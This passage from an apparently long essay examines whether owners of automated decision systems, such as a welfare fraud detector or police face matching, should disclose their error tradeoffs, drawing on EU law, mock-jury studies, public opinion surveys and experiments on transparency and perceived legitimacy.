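Differences in error rates between groups can mislead in a similar way. Suppose the office applies its 17% threshold to two districts with 1,000 claims each, and its calibrated score gives every claim either 5% or 50%. In one district 100 claims score 50%, and in the other 300 do. The office will wrongly flag about 6% of honest claimants in the first district and 18% in the second, although the score means the same thing in both. The gap alone does not show that the designers were careless or biased, but it may still be unfair to honest people in the second district, and an agency should have to explain it. Cofone and Strandburg describe another cause in child welfare, where agencies hold more data about poor families and so wrongly suspect more of them. An auditor would need to know which cause applied.

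These problems are a reason to keep the presumption rebuttable, and they make an explicit tradeoff more useful to the owner. If an office had already said it considers a missed fraud five times as bad as a wrongful flag, it could show that its threshold follows from that judgement, and people could argue about whether five is right. Without a ratio stated in advance, an office could invent one after seeing its errors. Cofone and Strandburg do not require owners to publish a cost ratio, but an owner could hardly justify a lopsided error profile without saying which error it considers worse.

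They would also use the error profile to test claims about gaming. If a fraud detector already misses many frauds, they would be suspicious of an office that resists disclosure because a few more fraudsters might get through. Setting B would attract this suspicion because it misses half of all frauds. But the inference is weak, since the office could reasonably worry about missing more frauds, whether it misses them now because its score is poor or because it wants to protect honest claimants.

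Many owners will reply that they don't know their error rates. Cofone and Strandburg treat this as a warning sign and suggest that regulators might ban a system whose owner can't supply an estimate. They also want owners to publish the method behind any estimate. Even without an estimate, owners can report how decisions are distributed across groups.

Further disclosure could happen in stages. An owner might first describe the system's objective and data sources, then reveal parts of the code or model if those answers raised concerns. The public would receive whatever information people can't use to game the system, while auditors, expert agencies or a court could examine the rest in confidence. Cofone and Strandburg concede that these reviewers may have conflicts of interest too. An auditor who depends on an agency for fees has a reason not to offend it, so someone also has to check how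 auditors are paid.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act contains part of such a scheme. Its strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider, usually the developer, must declare that level and the metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the provider must also use the instructions to tell the organisation using the system what could affect its accuracy and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as decisions about benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

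Neither article requires the provider to declare false positives and false negatives separately. A provider could report that the welfare office's detector is 89.5% accurate under setting A or 95.6% accurate under setting B, but neither figure would show how many of the errors affect honest people. The provider could also declare a metric that averages performance over all possible thresholds and leave the office to choose a threshold later. The Digital Services Act requires a little more of online platforms, which must report indicators of the error rates of their automated moderation.

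The instructions are written for the organisation that uses the system, but the public will be able to read many of them because providers must enter them in an EU database, with exceptions for law enforcement, migration and border control. Authorities can also demand the technical documentation, which must explain the main classification choices and what the system is designed to optimise. An inspector may find a cost ratio there if the provider built one in, but not if the welfare office set the tradeoff afterwards by moving the threshold.

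The General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals a separate right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated CK's credit too low. The Court held that CK was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to CK's data. Disclosing a complex formula would not be enough, but Dun & Bradstreet might satisfy the duty by explaining to what extent different personal data would have changed the result.

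The Court also rejected a general exemption for trade secrets. If a company believes an explanation would reveal one, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in that case. In *State v. Loomis*, by contrast, Wisconsin's highest court let judges consider a risk score whose workings the supplier kept secret. Cofone and Strandburg cite the European ruling as an example of disclosure to a trusted third party.

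Neither the AI Act's accuracy duties nor the ruling compels an owner to publish its threshold or cost ratio. But an explanation of the kind the Court suggested could still show one person where the threshold is. If a lender tells an applicant that another 200 euros of monthly income would have changed its decision, she can correct an error in her records or look for better-paid work. But a welfare office that tells a claimant it would not have flagged expenses below 30% of income helps him as much as if it had published the rule. The regulation lets national legislatures restrict the right to an explanation for purposes such as preventing crime, which could plausibly cover fraud detection. Disclosing an error profile would not create this risk of gaming, yet the ruling gave CK no right to learn how many creditworthy people the system turns away.

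## Numbers put to jurors, judges and the public

An owner who states an error tradeoff as a number expects caseworkers to apply it and the public to be able to say whether they agree with it. Most of the evidence on whether people use such numbers comes from research on trials, where psychologists have given mock jurors percentages since the 1980s.

### Whether jurors apply a stated threshold

The ordinary standard of proof in American civil cases is a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. Some graver matters, such as ending a parent's rights, require clear and convincing evidence, a standard between preponderance and proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton (1985) ran three experiments on whether mock jurors could tell these standards apart. Stricter standards made no difference to the verdicts when given in the usual legal wording, but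 when the standards were given as 51%, 71% and 91% certainty, the mock jurors found for the plaintiff less often as the figure rose. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reviews this and later research.

Legal wording has also performed poorly in other tests. Michael Cicchini, on his blog The Legal Watchdog (2018), reports that mock jurors who heard "reasonable doubt" without an explanation did not convict significantly less often than those who heard either of the lower standards. Explaining the phrase may not help much. In *An experimental exploration of reasonable doubt*, Aimone, Hudja and colleagues (2023) asked participants how much evidence they would need to convict. Participants read Wisconsin's definition, West Virginia's markedly different one, or none. In the working paper, Ralston, Aimone and colleagues (2022) conclude that all three groups behaved similarly, as if people keep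 the idea of reasonable doubt they already had. Wording can matter if the difference is stark enough. In 1976 Norbert Kerr and colleagues told some of their 645 student jurors that essentially any doubt was reasonable, and those students were the least likely to convict.

Results conflict on whether the number still works when a judge gives jurors the legal definition with it. In the 1985 experiments the number worked only by itself, but Kagehiro's 1990 review, *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, reports that the combination also worked. In research on climate reports, people understood the risks best when they saw words and numbers together. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%, but survey respondents took it to mean 65% to 75%. If a welfare office promises to stop payments only when fraud is "very likely", claimants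 may hear a weaker promise than the office intends.

Stating a number had less effect in a larger experiment. For the undergraduate thesis *Reasonable Doubt Instructions*, Au (2018) gave 704 people a written account of an armed robbery. Some read the ordinary instruction, and others were told to convict only if they were more than 91% confident, the figure implied by Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio. Those given the number did not understand or apply the standard any more consistently.

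This need not contradict Kagehiro and Stanton, who compared jurors given different numbers. Two jurors who both accept 91% as the certainty needed to convict can still disagree about whether the evidence makes guilt 80% or 95% likely. Software doesn't have this problem because it scores every case itself, so a published threshold describes an automated flag much better than a verdict, at least until a caseworker reviews the flag and makes her own estimate.

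Tribe feared that openly measuring doubt would make people more willing to sacrifice the innocent. Simon and Mahan (1971), in *Quantifying Burdens of Proof*, unexpectedly found the reverse among people deciding a case. They played a recorded homicide trial to 69 people on jury duty in Illinois. Of the 37 who gave a verdict immediately, 51% said guilty. The other 32 first estimated the probability that the defendant had done it, and 38% of them then said guilty. Among 88 students, the figures were 20% and 9%. Chance could explain the gap among the jurors because the groups were small, although the students showed the same pattern. The experiment didn't test Tribe's concern about the public, which would watch juries convict despite a stated doubt. The verdicts also had no consequences for a real defendant.

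### What people do with a tool's error rate

Knowing how often a system errs could make a caseworker more careful about relying on its flags. Jurors face a similar decision with forensic evidence. CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, describes a study in which mock jurors considered either fingerprint or voice-comparison evidence. Those who learned about error rates thought fingerprints less reliable and were more likely to acquit. People generally gave voice comparison less weight than fingerprints, and CSAFE suggests that error rates matter most for methods that people already assume are highly reliable. Software may be such a method, since mock jurors in the Blue Bus experiments readily trusted a computer program.

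The warning no longer reduced guilty verdicts when the fingerprint expert also gave a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the match is if the defendant left the print than if someone else did. Jurors may have set the general error rate aside once they had an impressive figure about the specific case. Caseworkers could likewise set aside a fraud detector's standard notice about its errors when it appears beside a high score, but a study of fingerprints can't establish that.

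How much she relies on a flag probably also depends on which figure she sees. Under setting B, the welfare office could truthfully tell her that its detector is 95.6% accurate or that 43% of its flags are wrong. The 95.6% mostly reflects thousands of honest claims she never sees, so it could easily make her trust a flag too much.

### How far judges and jurors differ

When a standard of proof doesn't state a number, people supply their own. Simon and Mahan asked judges, jurors and students how likely it had to be that a defendant committed the act before they would find him guilty. Judges and students both averaged 89%, and jurors averaged 79%. But 11 of the 69 jurors would have convicted at 50% or less, while 25 wanted complete certainty.

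Jurors and judges differed more over the civil standard. Judges put a preponderance of the evidence at 61% on average, and most chose figures just above one half. Jurors put it at 77%, almost the same as their figure for criminal guilt. Changing the legal wording may have so little effect on mock jurors because they already take the civil standard to be very demanding. Over 90% of the judges wanted to keep the existing system rather than have courts work from jurors' probability estimates. They believed jurors understood the standards and applied them as judges would.

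Jurors also wanted more certainty for serious crimes, with a median of 95% for murder and 75% for petty larceny. The judges' medians were 92% and 87%. The law sets the same standard for both crimes, so these answers give some support to Lillquist's view that people adjust a loosely worded standard to the case.

An appeals court later relied on this survey and misread it. In *In re As.H.* (2004), the only evidence against a boy accused of robbery in Washington, D.C. was an identification by the victim, who put her certainty at seven or eight out of ten. The majority overturned the finding of guilt, writing that "very few judges, if any" would accept an 80% probability as proof beyond a reasonable doubt and that none would accept 70%. But in Simon and Mahan's figures, 108 of the 347 judges who answered set their threshold at 80% or lower, including 27 at 70% or lower. The dissenting judge called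 the attempt to quantify the standard "a search for fool's gold". Despite misreading the survey, the court may have been right to distrust a single hesitant witness.

The case prompted a new survey, conducted between 2007 and 2012 and reported in *Legal Standards By The Numbers*. In it, 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, expressed six legal standards as percentages. The standard deviation measures how widely their answers varied around the average.

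| Standard | Typical use | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable articulable suspicion | A brief police stop | 42.1% | 22.5 |
| Probable cause | An arrest or search | 49.7% | 16.6 |
| Preponderance of the evidence | An ordinary civil verdict | 54.4% | 5.4 |
| Substantial probability | Detention before trial | 55.3% | 17.6 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Ending a parent's rights | 73.4% | 10.6 |
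| Beyond a reasonable doubt | A criminal conviction | 90.1% | 7.0 |

The judges disagreed most about the three standards they apply without a jury. For a police stop, a judge one standard deviation below the average would require a probability of about 20%, and one the same distance above it about 65%. If these thresholds reflect how bad each judge considers each error, the more permissive judge thinks missing an offender is about four times as bad as stopping an innocent person, while the stricter judge thinks the needless stop is nearly twice as bad as the miss. A person's chance of having such a stop ruled unlawful may therefore depend on a value judgement that neither judge has stated. The judges' answers did not depend on whether they had been elected or appointed.

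Judges seem to agree much more about reasonable doubt, and their average answer has barely changed since the earlier surveys. But small differences near 100% correspond to large differences in how judges weigh the two errors. A judge who answers 85% treats a wrongful conviction as about six times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and one who answers 95% treats it as 19 times as bad. Both answers are within one standard deviation of the average. When Judge Weinstein polled the ten judges of his court for *Fatico*, their answers ranged from 76% to 95%.

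Judges may also apply a different standard from the one they report in a survey. In Simon and Mahan's survey, 106 judges gave ten out of ten, but a judge who really required that would almost never convict. Schweizer (2013), in *The civil standard of proof*, found that Swiss judges and clerks name a high threshold for civil cases when asked directly, but treated the standard they actually use as a separate question. An engineer building judges' threshold into software therefore could not simply copy the average survey answer.

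### Whether the public agrees with Blackstone

Judges tend to say that convicting the innocent is the worse error, but whether the public agrees depends heavily on how a survey asks. When the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, asks whether a wrongful conviction or a wrongful acquittal is worse, about 75% choose the wrongful conviction (Bastian, *Aversion to Error*). In Britain in 2006, 52% chose the wrongful conviction, 30% chose the wrongful acquittal and 18% could not choose (ARK, *Role of Government IV, ISSP, Britain, 2006*).

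These polls did not offer "equally bad" as an answer. Garrett and Mitchell's *Error Aversions and Due Process* (2023) used national surveys of more than 12,000 people that did. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent* reports that 63% of those respondents rated false convictions and false acquittals as equally harmful. A sizeable minority thought false acquittals were worse. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents rated the errors as equal, as did at least half of respondents for crimes ranging from rape to drunk driving.

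Some of these people may only have meant that both errors are terrible. A similar ambiguity arose when Christopher Sanchez stood trial for assaulting a public servant. His lawyer wanted prospective jurors to rate their agreement with Blackstone's ratio from one to five, but the judge allowed only a question about whether they agreed. According to Garrett and Mitchell, the appeals court observed that a juror might disagree because no error is acceptable, or because ten is too high or too low. The survey answers also fit poorly with the thresholds people name. Someone who really thought the errors equally bad would convict at any probability of guilt above 50%, but Simon and Mahan's jurors gave an average threshold of 79%.

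Garrett and Mitchell found that most people would not accept several false acquittals to avoid one false conviction, and that many would accept several false convictions to avoid one false acquittal. These preferences also predict verdicts. In one study, people who gave priority to avoiding false acquittals convicted 58% of the time, compared with 25% for people who saw the same evidence but gave priority to avoiding false convictions. Garrett and Mitchell suggest that these attitudes may affect how convincing jurors find the prosecution's evidence. If so, giving every juror the same threshold would not remove the difference in verdicts.

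The American Judges Association's *Better to Let a Guilty Man Go Free?* (2015) summarises a study in which Nicholas Scurich asked more than 500 American adults to compare false convictions with false acquittals in two ways. As a matter of policy, most said that false convictions were worse, though they differed considerably over how much worse. Scurich then asked which error's consequences they would rather suffer themselves, drawing on the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", which asks people to judge a policy without knowing how it will affect them. More than a quarter effectively switched their preference. An agency basing its cost ratio on public opinion would have to choose between these questions, and could get a different ratio from each.

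Telling people the official ratio does not seem to persuade them to accept it. In later work by Garrett, Mitchell and two colleagues, participants read about a burglary trial in which the defence lawyer either made a standard argument or reminded the jury of Blackstone's maxim. The reminder has not so far changed the minds of participants inclined to convict. Perhaps they took it as advocacy and would have given more weight to a judge's instruction.

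Support for Blackstone's view may also be falling. *Citizen attitudes toward errors in criminal justice* (Xiong, Greenleaf and Goldschmidt) refers to its declining acceptance, and *To Convict an Innocent or to Let a Guilty Person Go Free* (Uhl, 2023) says it is losing popularity around the world. According to *Preferences for criminal justice error types*, the public's preference between the two errors correlates strongly with incarceration rates across countries.

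### Disagreement as a reason for silence

An agency that publishes its cost ratio may therefore discover that most people reject it. This is a serious argument against publishing a ratio for criminal trials. Defendants are few and often unpopular, and if legislators had to vote on a figure, they might choose one well below ten to one. A vague standard may protect defendants partly because no politician has to defend a number. The polls do not show that Blackstone was wrong, since a majority can be mistaken about what the state owes the people it accuses.

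Jurors still disagree when the tradeoff is left unstated, so each defendant's protection depends on who sits on the jury, as the gap between 58% and 25% suggests. Blackstone's maxim is also already well known.

With automated systems, the hidden ratio may be harsher than the public would choose. People who think the two errors are equally bad should prefer setting B, because setting A makes sense only if a missed fraud is at least about five times as bad as a wrongful flag. If the office kept quiet to avoid an argument, it would be protecting its own harsh policy rather than the claimants. However, opinions about trials may not carry over to benefits. When a court convicts the wrong person of a real crime, the offender usually goes free, whereas flagging an honest claim does not let another fraudster escape. People might also mind a flag much less than a conviction, so the office would have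 to ask them about flags.

When a tradeoff protects people from the majority, lawmakers can put the protection in a binding rule and publish it with the reasons. Garrett and Mitchell want courts to stop relying on jurors to share the law's values, and suggest stricter screening of cases before trial and tighter limits on evidence. A legislature could similarly bar welfare offices from stopping anyone's payments because of a score alone. The rule would protect claimants even if most voters and caseworkers thought it too generous.

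## Experiments on openness and perceived legitimacy

An agency might gain public acceptance by being open about its cost ratio, even if most people would reject the ratio itself. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people judge a decision partly by how an authority reached it, and accept unwelcome decisions more readily if they think the procedure was fair. Whether this helps an owner who states an error tradeoff depends partly on why people care about procedure.

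### Control and respect

John Thibaut and Laurens Walker argued in 1975 that people want a fair procedure because it gives them some control over the outcome. A claimant who can explain an odd entry in her accounts is more likely to keep her payments. In 1988, Allan Lind and Tom Tyler put more weight on what people infer from a procedure about their standing. An official who listens to a claimant shows respect for her, and she may value that even if it doesn't change the outcome.

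A hearing that comes too late to matter can separate these explanations, because it offers respect without control. Lind and two colleagues found in 1990 that such a hearing still made people see a procedure as fairer. But *Open Procedures and public legitimacy* (De Fine Licht and Naurin, 2010) cites research in which people who had a voice but little influence reacted worse than people who had no voice. De Fine Licht and Naurin expect openness to cause similar frustration if people learn more about what an authority does but cannot change it.

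A published error profile gives a claimant control only if she can use it, for example in an appeal. It could raise her sense of standing, because the office is treating her as someone entitled to an explanation, or lower it, because the office is also telling her that it was prepared to flag 950 honest people like her.

Procedure also seems to matter less to people than getting the result they want. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) reports 27 experiments in Sweden, mostly with high school students. In some, the researchers gave school classes an average of about $290 to either donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a celebration, and varied how each class made the decision. Getting the result they wanted raised students' acceptance about twice as much as a better procedure did. The gap was wider among 312 adults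 who read about a decision on religious symbols in schools. Getting the preferred result had an effect of 0.397, compared with 0.097 for holding a referendum instead of leaving the decision to experts.

Publishing the tradeoff may do little to reconcile a claimant to losing her payments, since that is the result she least wanted. In their 1996 review, *An integrative framework*, Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld concluded that fair procedures matter most to people with bad outcomes, but Esaiasson and colleagues found no sign of this in their data. Brockner and Wiesenfeld also explain that the fairness of a result matters more to people's satisfaction with it, while the fairness of the procedure matters more to their opinion of the institution. An office that was open about its errors might therefore improve its reputation without making flagged claimants any happier.

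### Open doors and reasons given afterwards

The political scientist Jenny de Fine Licht has tested openness in a series of experiments where participants read different versions of a story about a public decision. She distinguishes openness about the process, such as letting people watch a meeting, from openness about the rationale, which means explaining the decision afterwards.

In one experiment, upper secondary students read that representatives of students and teachers had met the principal to set rules on mobile phones and on complaints against teachers. Students who read only that the group had met in private and announced its decision thought the procedure the least fair. Students viewed a private meeting more favourably if the representatives explained their reasons afterwards. Letting students watch by webcam made no further difference by itself. They viewed an open meeting more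 favourably than a private one with reasons only when they also read an extract in which the representatives argued respectfully and were willing to change their minds. An extract full of threats and bargaining did not have this effect. De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011), in *Does transparency generate legitimacy?*, concluded that officials can make a private decision significantly more legitimate in people's eyes just by justifying it carefully afterwards.

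This supports publishing a ranking of errors with reasons, which also explains a choice without revealing the debate behind it. A board that broadcast its debate over settings A and B might do itself more harm than good if members traded votes on the threshold for votes on the budget. But the finding may not apply to error tradeoffs, because rules about phones don't require anyone to decide how many innocent people to accuse.

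People may also respond more to the appearance of openness than to openness itself. De Fine Licht's *Transparency actually* reports an experiment with 1,099 participants. Those who believed a process was open thought it fairer and were more willing to accept the decision, but their belief depended largely on cues, such as outsiders' statements about the process, and less on how open it was. Actual openness had no direct effect on acceptance. An office might therefore win acceptance by publishing a threshold from which readers can learn nothing about its priorities.

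A Dutch experiment involved a choice closer to an error tradeoff. A regulator that catches a school or health care provider breaking the rules can punish it or give it a second chance. Punishment may hurt pupils or patients who did nothing wrong, while a second chance may leave them exposed to the original problem. In *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues (2019) described this choice to some of their 1,546 respondents, who also read that the agency had first offered a second chance and later imposed a sanction. A control group read only a general description of the agency.

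People who read about the choice trusted the education and health inspectorates more than the control group did, but the difference for the financial regulator was not significant. The overall effect was small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in trust after setting aside differences between agencies (a partial eta squared of 0.020). Giving reasons raised trust more than giving other information did, but only for the education inspectorate.

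The result is encouraging for candour because learning that an agency had faced a hard choice did not make people trust it less. But the control group didn't read about any decision, so the extra trust could have come from learning that the agency acted against rule-breakers, especially since respondents generally preferred the eventual sanction to the second chance.

### Decisions about life and health

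De Fine Licht's 2011 study of health care had the opposite result. Participants read a newspaper article about a decision to stop publicly funding in vitro fertilisation and spend more on psychiatric care for adolescents. Some versions added that doctors had made the decision, others that politicians had, with or without advice from a panel of citizens. The control group learned only what the authorities had decided. De Fine Licht and Naurin report that this group trusted the health care institutions most, even more than people who read a favourable account of how citizens had taken part.

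Daniels and Sabin wanted health services to publish their reasons for rationing and hoped for the opposite result. But every participant, including the control group, knew which patients would lose and which would gain, so the experiment suggests a risk in describing how an authority made a painful choice, rather than in admitting that it made one.

*Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* (De Fine Licht, 2014) then tested whether the effect of openness depends on the subject of the decision. It compared decisions about culture and leisure with decisions about traffic safety among 1,032 participants. According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2014), officials in one story closed a library to fund a non-profit organisation, and in the other they built pedestrian crossings instead of traffic barriers. In some versions officials gave no account of the decision,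 in others they explained it afterwards, and in the most transparent ones they opened up the decision-making itself.

When openness was high, participants accepted the library's closure even if they disagreed with it. The same openness made them more willing to protest against the traffic decision, but they were less likely to protest if officials only explained their reasons afterwards. De Fine Licht concluded that openness can increase acceptance but is less effective when a decision involves life, death or well-being, and that justifications can bring benefits while avoiding some of the potential drawbacks. Summing up five experiments in her dissertation, *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box?*, she wrote that openness can even have a negative effect, most notably in decisions about life and death.

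Other researchers found a similar limit. *When policy transparency pays*, from Bocconi University, describes a survey experiment in which openness helped people understand a proposed policy. Those who understood it better were more willing to comply if it concerned quality of life, but not if it concerned safety, security or health.

De Fine Licht explains this pattern with the theory of taboo tradeoffs, which Alan Fiske and Philip Tetlock set out in 1997. They described four ways people deal with one another: sharing equally, deferring to rank, returning favours and trading at a price. People can make sense of choices within one of these spheres, even painful ones, but comparisons across spheres, such as putting a price on a life, strike them as immoral. Fiske and Tetlock accepted that officials sometimes have to make such comparisons, but thought officials must make them implicitly to avoid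 causing moral distress. Calabresi and Bobbitt had reached a similar view of tragic choices through a different argument.

The theory implies that how an owner describes a tradeoff matters as much as whether the owner discloses it. A hospital could say that its triage threshold weighs missed heart attacks against the cost of unnecessary overnight stays, which compares lives with money. It could also say that the bed used for an unnecessary stay would otherwise go to another sick patient, which compares one person's health with another's. Both descriptions could be true of the same threshold, but the theory predicts that only the first would provoke outrage.

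De Fine Licht's stories only partly fit the theory. Officials chose between fertility treatment and psychiatric care, which are both health care, or between crossings and barriers, which both protect people from cars. To see the choice as taboo, participants would have had to realise for themselves that more money could have spared officials from making it. They may have been uncomfortable less because of a taboo than because they saw that someone would be worse off.

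### Companies that wrote the comparison down

American product liability cases show how people can react when a company puts a price on safety. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after passengers suffered severe burns in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. According to Viscusi's *Corporate risk analysis* (2000), the jury did so partly because the company had explicitly compared the risk of burns with the cost of changing the design. MacCoun's *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* describes the earlier controversy over the Ford Pinto, which followed the revelation that Ford had used a cost-benefit analysis to reject an $11 safety change.

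Viscusi, an economist, gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service an account of a car accident to consider. The accounts differed in whether and how the company had analysed the risk beforehand. In one abstract, Viscusi writes that analysing the tradeoff between risk and cost made punitive damages more frequent. The abstract in the Vanderbilt University archive makes a weaker claim, that even sound analyses did not make punitive damages less likely.

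Viscusi's mock jurors also awarded higher damages against companies that had placed a higher value on human life. A carmaker that values a life at $5 million will install safety features that one using $1 million rejects as too expensive. But the jurors seem to have used the company's figure as a starting point for damages, so the more careful carmaker would face the larger penalty. In a later experiment that Viscusi reports in *Punitive Damages*, mock jurors again punished companies for balancing risk against cost, although the size of the awards depended on how the economic analysis was presented at trial.

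These are the most worrying results for an owner thinking of stating a cost ratio. If people reacted to public agencies the same way, a welfare office that had worked out its 17% threshold could look worse in court than one that had kept the supplier's default and never considered the consequences, even though the second office might well flag more honest people.

However, Viscusi compared companies that had done an analysis with companies that had not, rather than companies that published their analysis with companies that hid it. Jurors learned about the analysis only after someone had been hurt and the company had decided against a safety improvement. They might have been more forgiving if the company had told buyers about the risk and let them decide whether to pay for a safer car. Carmakers also differ from public agencies in that jurors may resent a company that profits from the risks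 it imposes.

### Job seekers who saw an error rate

Most experiments on automated decisions have varied who decides and what people can do about a decision. Lavanchy and colleagues (2023) found that job applicants consider fully algorithmic hiring less fair than hiring that involves a human. In a lending experiment, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) found that people valued explanations and the chance to contest a decision, but that adding a human supervisor did not make the process seem fairer. Lyons and colleagues (2022) found that rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out.

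Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people abandon an algorithm once they see it make a mistake, which suggests that publishing error rates could reduce support for a system's owner. In 2018 they found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even if the changes allowed were too small to improve them much.

Such studies rarely vary a system's error rate separately from its procedure, so they can't show whether people want an appeal because it corrects mistakes or because it treats them with respect. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) tested this by asking 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices, each between two hiring systems. They randomly varied six features of each system, including the share of qualified applicants it wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%).

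| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the probability that a job seeker chose it |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 0.287 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 0.285 |
| AI screens applicants before a human decides, instead of AI alone | 0.257 |
| Human review after a rejection | 0.156 |
| Option of human evaluation from the start | 0.129 |
| Meaningful explanation | 0.128 |
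| Independent bias audit | 0.068 |

Job seekers had to pick one system from each pair, so on average they chose a system 50% of the time. Offering an appeal raised this rate by 15.6 percentage points, from about 42% to about 58%. The two forms of human involvement together raised it by 27.2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from the effect of cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%.

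People valued an appeal almost equally whether mistakes were rare or common, and Wang and colleagues could rule out a change of more than 0.03 across the whole range of error rates. This suggests that people didn't value appeals only for correcting mistakes. If they had, they should have valued an appeal more against the worst system, where 30 of every 100 qualified applicants would have good grounds for one, than against the best, where ten would. People valued a human decision-maker slightly less, if anything, at a 30% error rate than at 10%, although that result depended on the statistical model.

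This fits Lind and Tyler's account better than Thibaut and Walker's, but it does not prove that job seekers wanted respect. They may have doubted that appeals would work at a company that makes so many mistakes. They may also have assumed that a company willing to hear appeals has a lower error rate than the one stated. The choices were hypothetical, and appealing took applicants no time or effort.

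Every participant saw an error rate for both systems in every choice, so the experiment shows that people prefer a lower rate to a higher one, but not whether they prefer to know the rate. It also left out half of the tradeoff, because participants weren't told how many unqualified applicants each system let through. Job seekers had no reason to object to these errors, since they neither saw them nor were harmed by them.

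The experiment suggests that a good error profile can't replace human involvement. An employer that cut its wrongful rejections to 10% but removed human decision-makers would gain about as much favour as it lost. The bias audit in the experiment added only modest favour, so owners who disclose the exact threshold only to an auditor may become more accountable without doing much to win over the people they judge. An audit of error tradeoffs might impress people more than the bias audit did.

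People can use a system without accepting it as legitimate. On average, participants rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 out of 5 and their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. About 8% doubted its legitimacy but still intended to apply. Welfare claimants have even less choice than job applicants because they can't take their claims to a different office.

### Testing a stated tradeoff against silence

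A direct test would keep the system and its decisions the same and vary only what the owner discloses. Participants could all read that the welfare office had flagged a claimant and held back her payment. One group would learn nothing about the office's errors. A second would read that the office considers a missed fraud worse than a wrongful flag, a third that it considers a missed fraud five times as bad, and a fourth that setting A flags 950 honest claimants and misses 100 frauds. Half of each of these last three groups would also read the office's reasons. A fifth group would learn the same facts from a leak after the office had refused to disclose them, because an office that stays silent risks being found out. Some participants would imagine being the claimant, and others would judge as taxpayers.

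None of the experiments above made this comparison. De Fine Licht mainly varied what people knew about the procedure, and Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues had no group that read about the regulator's decision without the tradeoff. Viscusi varied whether a company had analysed the tradeoff, and Wang and colleagues varied the size of the error rate. Researchers who gave mock jurors numerical standards of proof tested whether jurors would apply them, not whether the public would accept verdicts based on them.

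The test should also vary the tradeoff itself, because an office can win acceptance that it does not deserve. If disclosure raised acceptance equally for a threshold the office could justify and one it couldn't, it would be working as reassurance, and the office could use it to defend almost any threshold. If disclosure instead raised acceptance of the justifiable threshold and lowered acceptance of the other, people would be using the information to judge the office. A fall in acceptance can therefore be the right result, and De Fine Licht and Naurin point out that a loss of perceived legitimacy may be highly valuable when openness reveals corruption or other misconduct.

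Other ways of winning people over have the same problem. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues let people explore recordings of how others had experienced issues such as low pay. In their experiment with 181 participants, this raised the perceived legitimacy of decisions even though every decision went against the participant's stated preference. A welfare office could use such recordings to help claimants understand why it pursues fraud, but it could also use them to make a carelessly chosen threshold seem humane.

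Experiments also usually give participants true information, whereas the owners of real systems can choose what to reveal and change their behaviour accordingly. De Fine Licht and Naurin give the example of the EU's Council of Ministers. After television cameras entered its meetings, European commissioner Margot Wallström remarked that "we are gaining weight", because participants had much longer private lunches beforehand. In Sweden, where the public has a constitutional right to see official documents, officials learned to discuss sensitive matters without writing them down. A welfare office could publish a cautious threshold but tell caseworkers by telephone to stop payments in every flagged case.

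De Fine Licht and Naurin distinguish information that an authority releases from information that journalists or whistleblowers reveal. Naurin and another colleague found that a free press reduces corruption more than disclosure rules that governments carry out themselves. Outsiders are less likely to make an agency popular, because they tend to report what has gone wrong. But if an independent auditor can compare an office's published threshold for stopping payments with the payments it actually stopped, claimants have better reason to believe the office.

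## Thresholds in policing and criminal justice

In autumn 2024 British police chiefs raised the threshold on a national face-matching system to reduce its bias. They reversed the change the following month because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Hardly anyone outside government and policing knew how officials had handled this error tradeoff until both decisions became public in December 2025.

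### How the Police National Database matches faces

The database holds about 19 million photographs of people whom police have detained. An officer with a picture of an unknown person, such as a CCTV still, can search the database for that face with software from Cognitec, a German company. The software scores how closely each photograph resembles the picture and lists those that score above a threshold as possible matches. The score measures resemblance, so 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that two pictures show the same person. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the system, forces run about 25,000 searches a month. A trained operator and an investigating officer must compare the faces themselves and look for other evidence before acting.

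The Home Office commissioned that test from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, which describes it in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The testers added photographs of 401 actors, extras and police cadets to about 180,000 real custody images. They ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in this database and 3,914 for volunteers whose photographs they had left out, for whom any match was a false positive.

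| Threshold | Searches for an absent person that returned a wrong match | Searches that found the right person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 99.8% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 99.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 91.9% |

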